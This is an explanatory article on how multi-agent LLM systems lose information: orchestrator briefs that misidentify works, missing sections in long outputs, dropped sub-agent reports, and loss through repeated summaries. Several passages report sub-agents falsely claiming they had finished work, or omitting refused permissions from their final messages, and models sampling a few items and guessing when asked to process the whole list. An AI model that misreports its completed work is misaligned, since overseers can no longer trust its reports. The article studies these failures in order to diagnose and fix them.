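One of the newer books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, wrote a brief that told its sub-agent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The sub-agent followed the brief and correctly returned 2015 for the song, so the user got a wrong answer.

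Stojanovska and colleagues had a model compare the first brief for each book with the user's request and list everything the orchestrator had added. For older books, GPT-5 specified the type of work, such as "novel", in up to 98 per cent of briefs. Under forced delegation, 93 per cent of these additions were correct, compared with 6 per cent for books from 2026. When orchestrators named an author for a newer book, the name was always wrong, though GPT-5 named authors much less often for newer books than for older ones.

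The user's request contributed to the problem. It asked for the release year of each title in a list without saying the titles were books, so the orchestrator had to work out what they were. It could identify titles it knew from training, but it sometimes mistook a title it had never seen for a better-known work of the same name. Asking for "the release years of these novels" would probably have prevented many of these errors.

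A single agent also adds wrong details to its searches, but it can correct them more easily because it sees the results next to its own guess and still has the user's request, while a sub-agent has only the brief. When GPT-5 was the orchestrator, it asked a sub-agent for the most notable film titled *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The sub-agent found the novel three times in its searches, but it was looking for a film. It guessed the year 1913, and GPT-5 used that year in its answer.

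Such additions can also help. For the book *Sebring*, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author, which led the sub-agent to the right work. The researchers therefore doubt that banning additions would solve the problem.

Kolev complained of a similar case in everyday use of Cursor. He asked for "PRs for all of these changes", meaning requests to merge finished code. The orchestrator turned this into a long brief with outdated task lists and a guess at the branch, marked "likely". His sub-agent already had its own instructions for such requests, and he reports that the additions confused it. This is one user's account, and Cursor's reply left open whether the prompt or the model, Composer 2.5, was at fault.

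### Blocked pages and repeated briefs

False details about the type of work can't explain GPT-5's poor results on growth rates, where the user named the countries and the year. Part of the explanation may be that the orchestrator isn't told what went wrong during a search. In one run, it told a sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator sent more briefs that hit the same block.

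Web servers refused access in 13 per cent of page visits by single agents, 17 per cent under forced delegation and 20 per cent under optional delegation. On items where this happened, single agents still answered about 73 per cent correctly, compared with 54 per cent under forced and 52 per cent under optional delegation. The affected items differed between set-ups, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. The gap does fit the World Bank case, though, because a single agent gets the error directly and can try another site, while an orchestrator depends on the sub-agent to report it.

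Orchestrators also sent the same task again after 6.4 per cent of correct answers on older facts and 8.8 per cent on newer ones. They openly disagreed with correct answers much less often, at 0.3 and 0.2 per cent respectively. In one such case, gpt-oss-120b rejected 2016, the correct publication year of *A Gathering of Shadows*, in favour of 2022.

An orchestrator that receives a year without any evidence for it can reasonably ask again. But that uses up searches, and the second sub-agent starts without anything the first one learned. If the brief had required a source for each answer, the orchestrator could have used that source to judge the year instead of relying on its own memory.

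A less frequent fault was putting several items into one brief, against the instructions. This happened in 4.5 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's briefs under optional delegation, and less often with the other models. One sub-agent received five book titles but had two searches for all of them, because every sub-agent had the same budget.

### Instructions as a repair

The researchers tried two fixes, both extra instructions. One told agents not to repeat a search in different words, but it had almost no effect. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4 to 17.7 per cent for Qwen and rose from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.

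The other told sub-agents to report the address of every page they couldn't open. On questions about 2025 growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation. Both results are still far below the 0.89 it reached as a single agent. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64 under forced delegation and from 0.70 to 0.62 under optional delegation. Each of these figures is based on only 30 questions, each about four countries.

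Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. In AppSci-Bench, the two models that never lost the field name were both from 2026. But GPT-5.6 Sol is also from 2026, and in MS-Eval it lost more from delegation than any other model. Newer models also can't know facts from after their training cutoff, so the conditions that produced the song still exist for those facts.

### Detailed briefs or the whole context?

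Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several Claude agents search the web for one user. Willison quotes its advice that every sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, sub-agents with vaguer instructions repeated one another's work or left gaps. Early versions of the product also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The engineers corrected this mainly by rewriting prompts.

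Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent designs on the grounds that agents working on the same task need the full shared context. If that is right, better briefs can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because whoever writes the brief decides what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter.

The evidence on field names gives some support to both. One more line in the brief would have been enough, so the sub-agent didn't need the whole conversation. But a brief could contain all four of Anthropic's elements and still lack that line, since none of them covers the input format. Agents that could read the specification themselves never had the problem.

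The song example is harder to address with Anthropic's advice. The brief had a clear objective and an obvious output, a year, but it was false, and more detail of the same kind would have made it worse. A template can prompt the orchestrator to state the objective but can't check whether it is right.

Cognition's argument fits the results after the cutoff, where the single agents had all the context and did better on average. However, none of these studies tested sub-agents that inherit the full conversation, so we don't know how much of the loss this would prevent. Sharing everything can also hurt performance. In Microsoft's experiment with irrelevant files, GPT 5.4 did better without them. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 improved with sub-agents in MS-Eval, which is evidence against a general rule of avoiding them.

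I think the evidence supports having the orchestrator pass on the user's request and any specification word for word, and label its own additions as guesses. This would have delivered the field name and given the sub-agent a reason to question the song. It also uses far less context than sharing the whole conversation. But I am inferring this from the failures, and none of the four studies tested it.

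### A brief whose requirements can be checked

A good brief also lets the orchestrator compare the result with what it asked for. Lecture slides from UT Austin apply Anthropic's four elements in a short example about an outdated PDF. The sub-agent has to return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, and to stop after one testable cause or 12 minutes. Anyone who reads the reply can check whether these parts are there, which wouldn't be possible if the brief only said "Investigate the problem thoroughly."

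The brief in the twelve-country example already specified the number of sections and their minimum length. The version below, also invented, is just as specific about the other requirements.

> **The user's request, word for word:** "Write a report on economic growth in these twelve countries. Adjust all growth rates for inflation."
>
> **Objective:** Write the full text of the report. It goes into the final document unchanged, so do not send a summary or a message that the report is finished.
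>
> **Sections:** Use these eight headings, in this order: Investment, Trade, Employment, Prices, Public debt, Energy, Migration, Outlook. Write at least 400 words under each heading.
>
> **Table:** Include one row for each of these countries and no others: Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Peru, Uruguay, Vietnam. Give the latest annual rate of real GDP growth that is not a forecast, the year, the address of the page, and the words or table row on that page that contain the country's name and the rate.
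>
> **Sources:** Start with the World Bank's series NY.GDP.MKTP.KD.ZG. If a page does not open, use the national statistical office. List every page that did not open.
>
> **Boundaries:** Do not take any rate from memory. If you cannot find one, keep the row and write "not found". Stop after 80 searches. If anything is unfinished, name the missing sections and rows at the top of your reply.
>
> **Unconfirmed:** The World Bank has probably published rates for 2025 for all twelve countries. If its pages show otherwise, go by the pages and say so.

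With the original brief, the orchestrator could spot the missing sections, the missing country and the short Energy section, but not the swapped rates. Under the new version, the sub-agent has to quote the words that contain both the country and the rate, so Kenya's row should come with a passage about Kenya. If that passage gives 5.1 per cent and the table gives 2.4, the orchestrator can see the error without opening the page. A sub-agent could still miscopy or invent the passage, so the orchestrator should open at least some of the pages.

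The instruction to keep a row and write "not found" gives the sub-agent an acceptable way to report a gap. Without it, a sub-agent that has to return twelve rates may fill in the last one from memory. The list of unopened pages is the same fix that helped GPT-5 but coincided with worse results for gpt-oss-120b, so it is worth testing on the model in question before relying on it.

The last paragraph of the brief separates what the orchestrator believes from what the user asked for. The World Bank may not yet have a 2025 rate for every country, and a sub-agent that mistook the orchestrator's belief for a requirement might return a forecast to meet it.

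## Why do requested sections and list items go missing?

A sub-agent may return only six sections even when its brief names eight, though the list of headings lets the orchestrator notice the gap. Researchers have offered several explanations. The model may reach a fixed limit on output length, or it may have been trained to write short answers. It may also lose track of its position in a long sequence. And without a written list of everything required, it can't easily tell when it has finished. The right fix depends on the cause, since raising the output limit won't help a model that stops long before reaching it.

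### A hundred sections, requested several times

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a requested long document models write. In its benchmark, VOLTBench, models must write between 5 and 500 sections in a single response. The tasks include novels, diaries and customer-service dialogues, as well as structured material such as Python functions and company profiles. The prompt gives the number of sections, with instructions not to stop until all of them are complete and to end with the word "finished".

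Each model gets the same instruction several times, since one run can't show whether a short answer was an accident. For N runs with lengths L₁ to L_N and an average length μ, the researchers calculate a length variation coefficient:

LVC = √((1/N) × Σ(Lᵢ − μ)²) / μ

This is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, so it allows comparisons between long and short outputs. For the number of sections C in each run, with average μ_C, they use the standard deviation itself:

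FSD = √((1/N) × Σ(Cᵢ − μ_C)²)

Neither formula includes the number of words or sections the prompt asked for, so if five runs of the growth report all returned the same six of the eight requested sections, the FSD would still be a perfect 0. Separate scores measure how close the output comes to the target.

The table shows results for 100 sections with a total target of 20,000 words.

| Model | Average sections | FSD | Average words | LVC |
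| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.0 | 176 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1,198 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 | 1.4 | 959 | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 2.1 | 445 | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.7 | 1.7 | 1,854 | 2.2% |
| LongWriter-8B | 45.0 | 21.4 | 6,320 | 45.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most stable output of the models tested, but it consistently delivered less than one per cent of the requested text. He and colleagues call this "pseudo-stability". On another benchmark, their base model similarly averaged 870 words for a target of 2,000 and 913 words for a target of 16,000. A sub-agent can likewise omit the same sections every time, so a developer who tests a brief three times and gets the same six sections can't assume the output is complete.

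Models did much better on shorter requests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all 50 sections whenever the prompt asked for 50, although no model completed a request for more than that. A report with eight sections is near the easy end of this range, but some models failed even at similar lengths. LongWriter averaged three sections out of five, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no trouble with five but became erratic at ten.

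The averages probably come from very few runs. The researchers specify five runs per instruction, but five whole numbers can't average 4.33, the unrounded figure for DeepSeek-R1.

### Running out of room

A provider or developer normally sets a maximum output length in tokens. If a model reaches it, the text breaks off and any remaining sections or list items are missing. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and that reasoning can use up part of the limit. For one benchmark, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) allowed most models 256 tokens per answer but gave GPT-5.5 2,048, since its reasoning counted towards the limit.

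*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests fifteen models, most of them from 2026, on a long list under such a limit. Each model received 2,000 short texts and had to say which of two labels applied to more of them, such as whether more texts named a person or a place. The texts were easy, as two models had already labelled each of them correctly on its own. But the limit was 20,000 tokens including reasoning, or ten tokens per text.

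In one run, Qwen3.6-Plus skimmed roughly the first 450 texts, then labelled the texts one by one until it ran out of budget at number 1,954. The researchers had reserved a few tokens for its final answer, so it still returned a label. The label was wrong, and nothing in the answer showed that the model had stopped before the end of the list. The same could happen to a sub-agent that has to read 2,000 customer reviews and report the general mood in one sentence.

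Raising the token limit from 20,000 to 100,000 helped a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The share of its runs that gave no usable answer fell from 33.7 to 1.1 per cent, and the share that gave a correct answer rose from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent.

Even with a larger budget, the model didn't always go through the whole list. Its written reasoning mentioned all 2,000 texts in 117 of 270 runs, up from 18, but in 101 runs it still mentioned fewer than a quarter of them. Other models took similar shortcuts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's output described labelling every text as "impractical", and gpt-oss-120b looked at about ten texts and guessed. Adding an explicit warning against sampling to the prompt made little difference.

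A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it computes, so a text the reasoning doesn't mention may still have influenced the answer. The effect of text order is more direct evidence of neglect. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders of the same texts. Models generally did best when the texts with the more common label came first, which would make sense if they gave too little weight to the rest.

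The token limit was also the main cause of failure in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find a particular sequence in a long list. Raising the limit improved GPT 5.4's results but didn't always help. Some open models wasted their tokens by copying out large parts of the list or repeating the same line.

An output limit can't explain the worst results on VOLTBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped after an average of 176 words, although it could write far longer texts and other models in the same test wrote thousands of words.

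### A habit of short answers

If a model mostly sees short answers in training, it may learn to end its answers early even when the prompt asks for more. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to a shortage of long examples in the data used to train models to follow instructions. LongWriter is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on long texts, so comparing the two models gives a rough test of this idea. On the 100-section task, the ordinary Llama model averaged 350 words and 4.3 sections, while LongWriter averaged 6,320 words and 45 sections.

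The extra training didn't help with every task. LongWriter did much worse at generating user profiles than the Llama model it came from, and the researchers suspect its training data contained nothing similar. LongWriter's long texts were also unreliable, and many were repetitive.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) tested the same tendency with everyday requests. GPT-4o listed five challenges in aligning AI with human values when asked for at least eight. It covered three of the five topics in a question about quantum mechanics, and wrote a 326-word essay when asked for 1,000 words. A DeepSeek model wrote 130 words for the same essay.

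Adding an instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible brought GPT-4o's essay to 988 words and DeepSeek's to 712. So GPT-4o could write the full length, but a word count in the prompt wasn't enough to make it do so. The same instruction made the answer about alignment slightly shorter, from 299 to 269 words.

The study tested only three prompts, on models that developers have since replaced. Ma and Liu also made the sampling more random when they added the instruction, so they can't say how much of the change came from the instruction. Their list example is still useful for anyone who checks such output, because the answer with five of eight items scored 0.90 out of 1 for topic coverage. That score looked for expected concepts and didn't count the items.

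### From Chapter 10 to Chapter 40

Some outputs on VOLTBench skip the middle but still include an ending. In one published case, Qwen2.5-7B had to write 40 diary entries and instead wrote a fantasy novel about a character called Lila. Chapters 1 to 10 appear in order, and Lila founds a museum in Chapter 10. The next heading is Chapter 40, in which she sits alone in the museum's hall and looks back on her life. The word "finished" follows. The model left out 29 chapters, but a reader who looked only at the beginning and the end would not notice the gap.

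Other outputs stop early. The same model ended another story after three chapters by asking, as if it were the user, for more detail about the creatures in the forest. Sometimes a model closes with a phrase such as "I hope these sections are helpful." In a third pattern, the text continues but becomes meaningless. One novel was coherent for 18 chapters, but by Chapter 21 it consisted of repeated phrases like "greatly esteemed."

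He and colleagues looked for signs of these failures inside two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. When a model produces a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the calculation. The researchers averaged the weights on the prompt words that state the requirements and plotted this average for every step of a 40-section task.

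While a model is writing its sections properly, the curve peaks at the start of each one. In the trace from Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks disappear after about 1,500 tokens and the text becomes repetitive, which the researchers call "attention collapse". Qwen2.5-7B shows "attention instability", with an unusually high peak at about token 750, just before the model jumps to the last section.

### Does fading attention cause the omission?

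The traces are consistent with a model losing track of the instructions, but they could equally be a by-product of the failure. A model presumably has to refer back to the prompt to write the heading "Chapter 11", which would produce a peak. If it stopped writing new headings for some other reason, the peaks would stop too.

The high peak before the jump to Chapter 40 has the same problem. It comes only just before the jump and may be part of the calculation the model uses to select the final heading. It would help to know how often such a peak appears when a model goes on to write the next section correctly. A better test would be to directly change only the attention weights and see whether the missing sections return.

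He and colleagues describe the traces as correlational evidence and accept that training data, difficulty with distant positions in a text, or limits on memory may also contribute. They are less careful elsewhere. For example, they attribute some early endings to a full context pushing out the prompt, but one of the outputs they discuss stopped after only 313 tokens.

They also measured how far a model's internal state drifts from its state at token 100, and they attribute the base model's failure to this drift. Similarity to the token-100 state falls to 0.30 by token 5,000, compared with 0.69 for the version with their repair. But at token 1,000 it is still 0.87, slightly higher than in the repaired version. The base model averages 445 words on this task, so it usually stops before the drift becomes large. Drift therefore can't explain why most runs end so soon, though it might help explain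 the repetitive novels.

Random sampling isn't the main cause either. Qwen2.5-7B wrote only 14.2 of 50 sections on average even when it always chose the most probable token.

### Preventing the model from stopping

The researchers' repair is called GLoBo, short for "Stable Generation via Logits Boosting". Logits are the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. GLoBo changes these scores while the model writes:

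1. When a section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph and then raises the score of the next section's heading.
2. If the section continues for about another 100 tokens without such a break, GLoBo raises the score anyway.
3. Until the last section, it blocks the token that ends the text, as well as conversational phrases such as "I hope these".

On the 100-section task, GLoBo increased Qwen2.5-7B's output from 10.3 sections and 445 words to 88 sections and 15,651 words. Simpler changes to how the model selects tokens produced between 22 and 28 sections. GLoBo reduced writing speed by about 11 per cent, and human raters scored its text higher than the base model's for fluency and coherence.

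This experiment is stronger evidence about the cause than the attention traces are, because the researchers changed something and the sections appeared. Qwen2.5-7B could write dozens more sections than it normally did. It usually fell short because it ended the text or moved on too soon, which fits a learned habit of short answers. The result doesn't show that attention was at fault, since GLoBo acts on the output scores. The attention peaks did return at the start of each section with GLoBo, but that would be expected if headings cause the peaks.

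GLoBo produced 148 per cent more output than LongWriter, with 69 per cent less variation, though the paper describes these as gains over the base model. Compared with its actual base model, GLoBo produced about 35 times as much text, while the LVC fell only from 17.0 to 14.0 per cent.

GLoBo also fell short, averaging 45 of 50 sections and 15.25 of 20, although its rules forbid the model to stop before the last one. The average of 15.25 and the reported FSD of 8.23 would fit three complete runs and one with a single section. That run may have hit a limit on total length, or the program may have failed to recognise its headings. GLoBo's reported score of 100 per cent for structured content seems to ignore the missing sections, because by the paper's own formula 88 correct sections out of 100 should score at most 88 per cent.

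Most orchestrators couldn't use GLoBo because it needs control over the model's scores at every step and a known number of sections. An orchestrator can get a similar effect by requesting one section per call. A program then determines when the report is complete, and a sub-agent that writes only the section on public debt can't skip to the outlook. This arrangement would cost more and could make the sections repeat one another, and VOLTBench doesn't test it.

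### When there is no list to follow

The growth report has a fixed list of twelve countries, so the sub-agent can compare its table with the brief before it stops. If a brief instead asks for every country that has raised its tariffs since 2020, the sub-agent has to find the countries itself and judge when it has found them all.

In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) argue that a model would miss items in such a task even if it had no length limit. Without a prepared structure, it has no criterion for when the list is complete, so it may overlook some items and repeat others. A length limit makes this worse, because the model may stop early and leave out items it has already identified.

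Their method, EVE (Extraction–Validation–Enumeration), divides the work into three stages. First, the model answers several independent queries for the complete list, and a program combines the answers. Next, the model votes several times on whether each candidate belongs in the list or is another name for an item already there. Finally, a program goes through the accepted items one at a time and has the model write about each.

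The reasoning behind the first stage is simple probability. If query i finds a given item with probability pᵢ, and the queries are independent, the chance that at least one of M queries finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_M)

Chen and Fleming tested this on 100 patents, asking models to extract all the sensors, controllers and actuators of a technical system. One query found 65.6 per cent of the correct items on average, and four together found 92.1 per cent. If the four queries had been independent and equally good, the expected figure would be 98.6 per cent. The difference suggests that the queries tend to miss the same items, perhaps because those items appear only in passing in the patent. A fifth or sixth query would probably add little.

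This test included models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so newer models may miss fewer items on the first attempt. It supports the argument about unlimited length only indirectly, because it varied the number of queries, not the space for the answer. It does show that a model often leaves out items it is able to find, which a lack of ability alone can't easily explain.

The results favour splitting the work on open-ended lists. One or more sub-agents could first collect the items, and the orchestrator could then put the finished list in the brief for the sub-agent that writes the text. Items that every search missed would still be absent, but the writer could no longer drop a listed item unnoticed.

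### What has improved in the models of 2026?

Newer models write much longer texts in one response. When *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, set no length limit, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 7,100 words per document and GPT-5.4 wrote about 5,900. The growth report needs at least 3,200 words for its eight sections, so a habit of short answers should no longer be a serious obstacle for these two models.

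Some new models lose sections because they write too much. With a limit of 3,000 words, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote about 3,650, and 27 of its 30 documents reached the limit. GPT-6 Astra stayed within it every time. The benchmark cuts off the excess, so anything a model leaves for the end is lost. A brief with a maximum length should therefore set a word limit for each section, or long early sections may cause the last one to be cut off. The provider's content filter also cut short 9 of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 documents.

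Agents still find it difficult to complete every step of a task. *ClawForge* (2026) gives agents multi-step tasks at a computer's command line and scores both full and partial success. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 45.3 per cent of the tasks, with a partial score of 0.79 out of 1. GPT-5.3-Codex had a higher partial score, 0.82, but fully completed only 40.6 per cent. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, fully completed almost as many, 39.5 per cent. Some models worked efficiently but missed one final operation.

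Small failure rates on each part of a task can add up to a low rate of full success, as with the tasks in the simulated company. The gap in ClawForge also includes steps that an agent carried out wrongly, so it doesn't measure omissions alone.

None of these tests repeats VOLTBench's request for 100 sections, so it is unknown how many a model like GPT-6 Astra would write. The closest evidence on long lists comes from the models that had to label 2,000 texts. In the four models whose reasoning the researchers could analyse, nearly every text appeared in the reasoning when there were 100 or 200, but on average fewer than a fifth did when there were 2,000. Telling a model to work in batches within one response did not consistently help. Chen and colleagues recommend research into systems that process items separately and combine the results with a program. For a sub-agent with 2,000 reviews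 to read, that could mean ten or twenty calls, each with a list short enough for the model to finish.

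## Why does a summary come back when the full text was requested?

Suppose the orchestrator in the twelve-country example, which asked for at least 3,200 words, gets back only 23: "The report is complete and covers all eight sections. Growth was strongest in Asia, and most of the countries reduced their public debt."

The sub-agent may have written the full report, but it got lost on the way back. The software around the sub-agent may have asked for a summary or produced one itself. Or the sub-agent may never have written the report. The orchestrator sees the same 23 words in all three cases, but it can fetch a lost report. If the report was never written, all the work remains to be done.

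### Full reports that don't arrive

Usually only a sub-agent's final message returns to the main agent, so anything it wrote earlier can get lost. In the forum thread *Reports Not Reaching the Main Agent*, a user with a July 2026 version of Cursor reported this as a recurring problem, and Cursor replied that it had reproduced the fault. The sub-agent writes its detailed findings and then a short closing message. Sometimes only the closing message reaches the main agent, which then runs the sub-agent again to get the detail.

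Cursor doesn't explain why the sub-agent adds that message, but a tool call after the report could easily lead to it. If the sub-agent finishes the report and then ticks off an item on its task list, it has to write one more message, and "Full report above" becomes the final one. The report is above that message in the sub-agent's context, but not in the orchestrator's.

A sub-agent's result can also be lost on its way back to the main agent. According to the thread *Subagent (Bugbot) completes but result returns "connection was interrupted"*, Cursor's built-in code review sub-agent, Bugbot, reviewed a small change within seconds and saved the complete answer to disk, but the main agent received only an error message. Cursor confirmed the bug, which also affected its security reviewer, and said that restarting the review would hit the same fault. It later said it had changed how it handles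 connections, so newer versions may behave differently. An error message is at least easier to notice than an incomplete result that looks like a finished report.

Some systems limit how much text the orchestrator can read at once. *Child Agent Output Size Limits*, from the manual of the agent platform Kindo, gives a maximum of 48 KiB, or roughly 8,000 English words, per read of a sub-agent's transcript. A longer transcript normally takes several reads. But if a single message exceeds the limit, Kindo keeps the beginning and the end and drops the middle. In the manual's example, a 192 KiB message is cut to 48 KiB, so three quarters of the text is missing. The result could resemble the story that jumped from Chapter 10 to Chapter 40, but Kindo marks the cut and reports both sizes in a separate data field. The growth report, at about 20 KB, would fit within the limit.

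According to Anthropic, when a sub-agent's answer breaks off partway, Claude Code prompts the sub-agent to continue before returning the answer. If a background sub-agent still fails, the error message to the orchestrator includes the sub-agent's last output.

### Do Claude Code's teammates deliver their reports?

Claude Code also has an experimental team mode, off by default, in which several instances work side by side and message one another. When this mode is on, a sub-agent the orchestrator gives a name starts as a "teammate", even if the user never asked for a team. Users have disagreed about what happens to a teammate's final message.

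*Your Claude Code Subagent Said It Was Done. It Wasn't*, a blog post by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, claims that the message reaches nobody. According to the post, the lead (the team's orchestrator) learns only that the teammate has gone idle, unless the teammate sends its report with a separate messaging tool. The post cites the now-closed GitHub issue 54323, "Subagent Responses Not Returned to User", as a record of the confusion.

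Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* contradicts this, stating that the idle notification includes the teammate's final answer. The software may have changed since the blog post, and the manual is the better guide to current versions. But the manual describes other ways to lose a message. Claude Code removes entries from a teammate's mailbox file if they don't match the required format, and reports them as errors. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews every message between agents and can block it from reaching the recipient.

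Claude Fast's attempt at a fix is useful to know about even if the fault no longer exists. The company told its agents to send their reports with the messaging tool *if* they were running in team mode, and both agents that read this sent nothing. When the brief gave the same instruction without the condition, the one agent tested complied. Three runs are too few to establish much, but it is a sensible proposed explanation that nothing in the agent's context showed whether it was in a team. The orchestrator's side has that information, so the brief should state how to deliver the report.

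### When the orchestrator only thinks the report is missing

An orchestrator can misreport what it has received. In litecode's Cursor thread *Agent offers to run sub-agent but cant see results in 'user-visible summary'*, a main agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed it couldn't see a sub-agent's checklist and began to redo the audit itself. Cursor replied that the model should have been able to read the result and had probably hallucinated the restriction. Cursor tells its main agent not to repeat results the user can already see, and it suggested that Opus 4.7 had applied this instruction too literally.

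In another thread, *I think Cursor is having issues seeing results from Subagent reviews*, the main agent kept waiting for two sub-agents that Cursor showed as finished. The user opened both reports and pasted them in by hand. When a main agent reports that a sub-agent's report is missing, the report may already exist, so it makes sense to look for it before requesting another.

### Systems that ask for a summary

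Sometimes a sub-agent returns a summary because it was designed to. Anthropic's manual, for example, describes a sub-agent as a worker that returns "only the summary" to the main conversation.

Returning summaries saves context, as a calculation in *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper describes Inspectra, a platform on which language models test software for security flaws in several phases. Its example assumes a context of 200,000 tokens, with 12,000 taken up by standing instructions and tool descriptions. If each phase adds 28,000 tokens of raw output, the context has room for fewer than seven phases. If each phase returns a summary of 1,500 tokens instead, it has room for 125. When the task is to write a text, though, the 28,000 tokens might be the text that was requested.

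The orchestrator can receive a summary even when the sub-agent wrote the full text as requested. On Kindo, a separate summariser reads the sub-agent's whole conversation and gives the orchestrator a short summary, a list of key findings and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. The orchestrator gets the full text only if it opens the transcript. When the next step needs a large dataset word for word, Kindo recommends keeping the work inside one agent or passing the data through outside storage.

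The orchestrator may also rewrite output that it received in full. In the LangChain forum post *Preventing sub agents structured output post processing in a deep agent*, SeccoMaracuja asked how to stop a main agent from reworking its sub-agents' tables and database code before showing them to the user. The sub-agents' output had already passed an automatic format check, but someone replied, quoting the library's source code, that the checked data object never reached the main agent. According to the library's manual, the object now does reach the main agent, so the library has probably changed since then. Even so, a format check on a sub-agent's output can't stop the orchestrator from rewriting it afterwards.

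### How much survives repeated summaries?

A fact may pass through several summaries before it reaches the user. With Claude Code's default of three layers below the main conversation, the deepest sub-agent summarises what it has read, the two above it summarise what they receive, and the orchestrator summarises once more for the user. That makes four steps, or hops. If every hop keeps a fraction r of the facts it receives, the share S that survives h hops is

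S = r^h

| Kept at each hop | After 1 hop | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 85% | 85% | 72% | 61% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

If the summary at each of the four hops keeps 90 per cent of the growth rates it receives, about eight of the twelve would reach the user on average. Cutting the hops from four to two helps about as much as halving the loss at each hop from 10 to 5 per cent.

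Noumi and colleagues apply the same formula to a model reading code that is too large for one context. The model works through the code in batches and carries a summary from each batch to the next. If each summary keeps 85 per cent of the detail, which they consider generous, about half the detail from the first batch is gone by the fifth. This figure is calculated from the formula, not measured in real summaries.

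The formula assumes that every fact is equally likely to survive each hop, whatever its type or history. Real summaries probably keep prominent facts more often than details. Suppose half the facts are prominent and survive each hop 99 per cent of the time, while the other half are details and survive 81 per cent of the time. The first hop still keeps 90 per cent of all facts. After four hops, 70 per cent of all facts remain, slightly more than the formula predicts, but only 43 per cent of the details do. The word "forecast" beside a growth rate is probably such a detail.

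Some hops can also lose more than others. Three hops that each keep 90 per cent of the facts and one that keeps half leave 36 per cent. The formula counts only lost facts, so it doesn't cover a figure that survives every hop but ends up beside the wrong country.

### Reports that the sub-agent never wrote

A sub-agent can also report success without writing the requested output, as Noumi and colleagues found theirs "occasionally" did. If nothing checked for the missing output, the next stage skipped an entire class of security flaws, and the result looked the same as it would for a program without those flaws. The AFM agent that explained how to rank research groups without ranking any is a milder case, because a reader could at least see that the ranking was missing.

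Claude Fast describes one session in which four agents reported that they had finished their work, but none had. One claimed to have loaded data into a database, but the database was unchanged. All four had been refused permission for something they needed, and their instructions didn't tell them how to report a refusal. Another agent wrote that it had sent its report, but its transcript contained no call to the messaging tool.

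These accounts don't show how common false claims of completion are. Noumi and colleagues give no rate, and Claude Fast chose its examples for a post advertising a product meant to catch such failures. The accounts do suggest that some false claims begin when a sub-agent meets an obstacle, such as a refused permission, and leaves it out of its final message. A second attempt with the same brief would then meet the same obstacle.

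### How to tell the causes apart

The sub-agent's transcript usually shows why it returned a summary. Cursor saves the transcript as a file in a `subagents` folder under `~/.cursor/projects/`. Claude Code also keeps sub-agents' transcripts in separate files, which it deletes after a set period. On Kindo, the orchestrator can request an outline with one line per message and then read only the messages it needs.

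In the growth report, one could search the transcript for the section on migration. The heading alone proves nothing, since the brief is part of the transcript and names all eight headings. The search has to find several hundred words on migration that the sub-agent wrote itself, either in a message or in a command that saves a file. The next step is to compare this with the text that reached the orchestrator:

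| The sub-agent wrote | The orchestrator received | Likely explanation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The full report, then a short closing message | The closing message | The report got lost on the way back |
| The full report as its final message | An error or nothing | The return channel failed |
| The full report as its final message | A summary | The software summarised it |
| The full report as its final message | The full report | The orchestrator shortened it for the user |
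| A summary, as its instructions required | The summary | The system asked for a summary |
| A summary or an announcement, despite a request for full text | The same text | The sub-agent never wrote the report |

The last two rows differ only in the instructions, so distinguishing them requires reading both the brief and the sub-agent's standing instructions. These can conflict, as when the brief specifies 3,200 words and the standing instructions specify a concise summary. The transcript alone may not show why the sub-agent followed one over the other.

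Two Claude Code features could mislead someone who checks the orchestrator's side. Sub-agents run in the background by default, so the immediate reply to the orchestrator only confirms the launch, and the report arrives later. Claude Code also scans each sub-agent's final message for text that imitates system instructions. The scan may add a warning line or a few backslashes, but it never removes or rewords anything, so it can't explain a short report.

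### Different repairs for different causes

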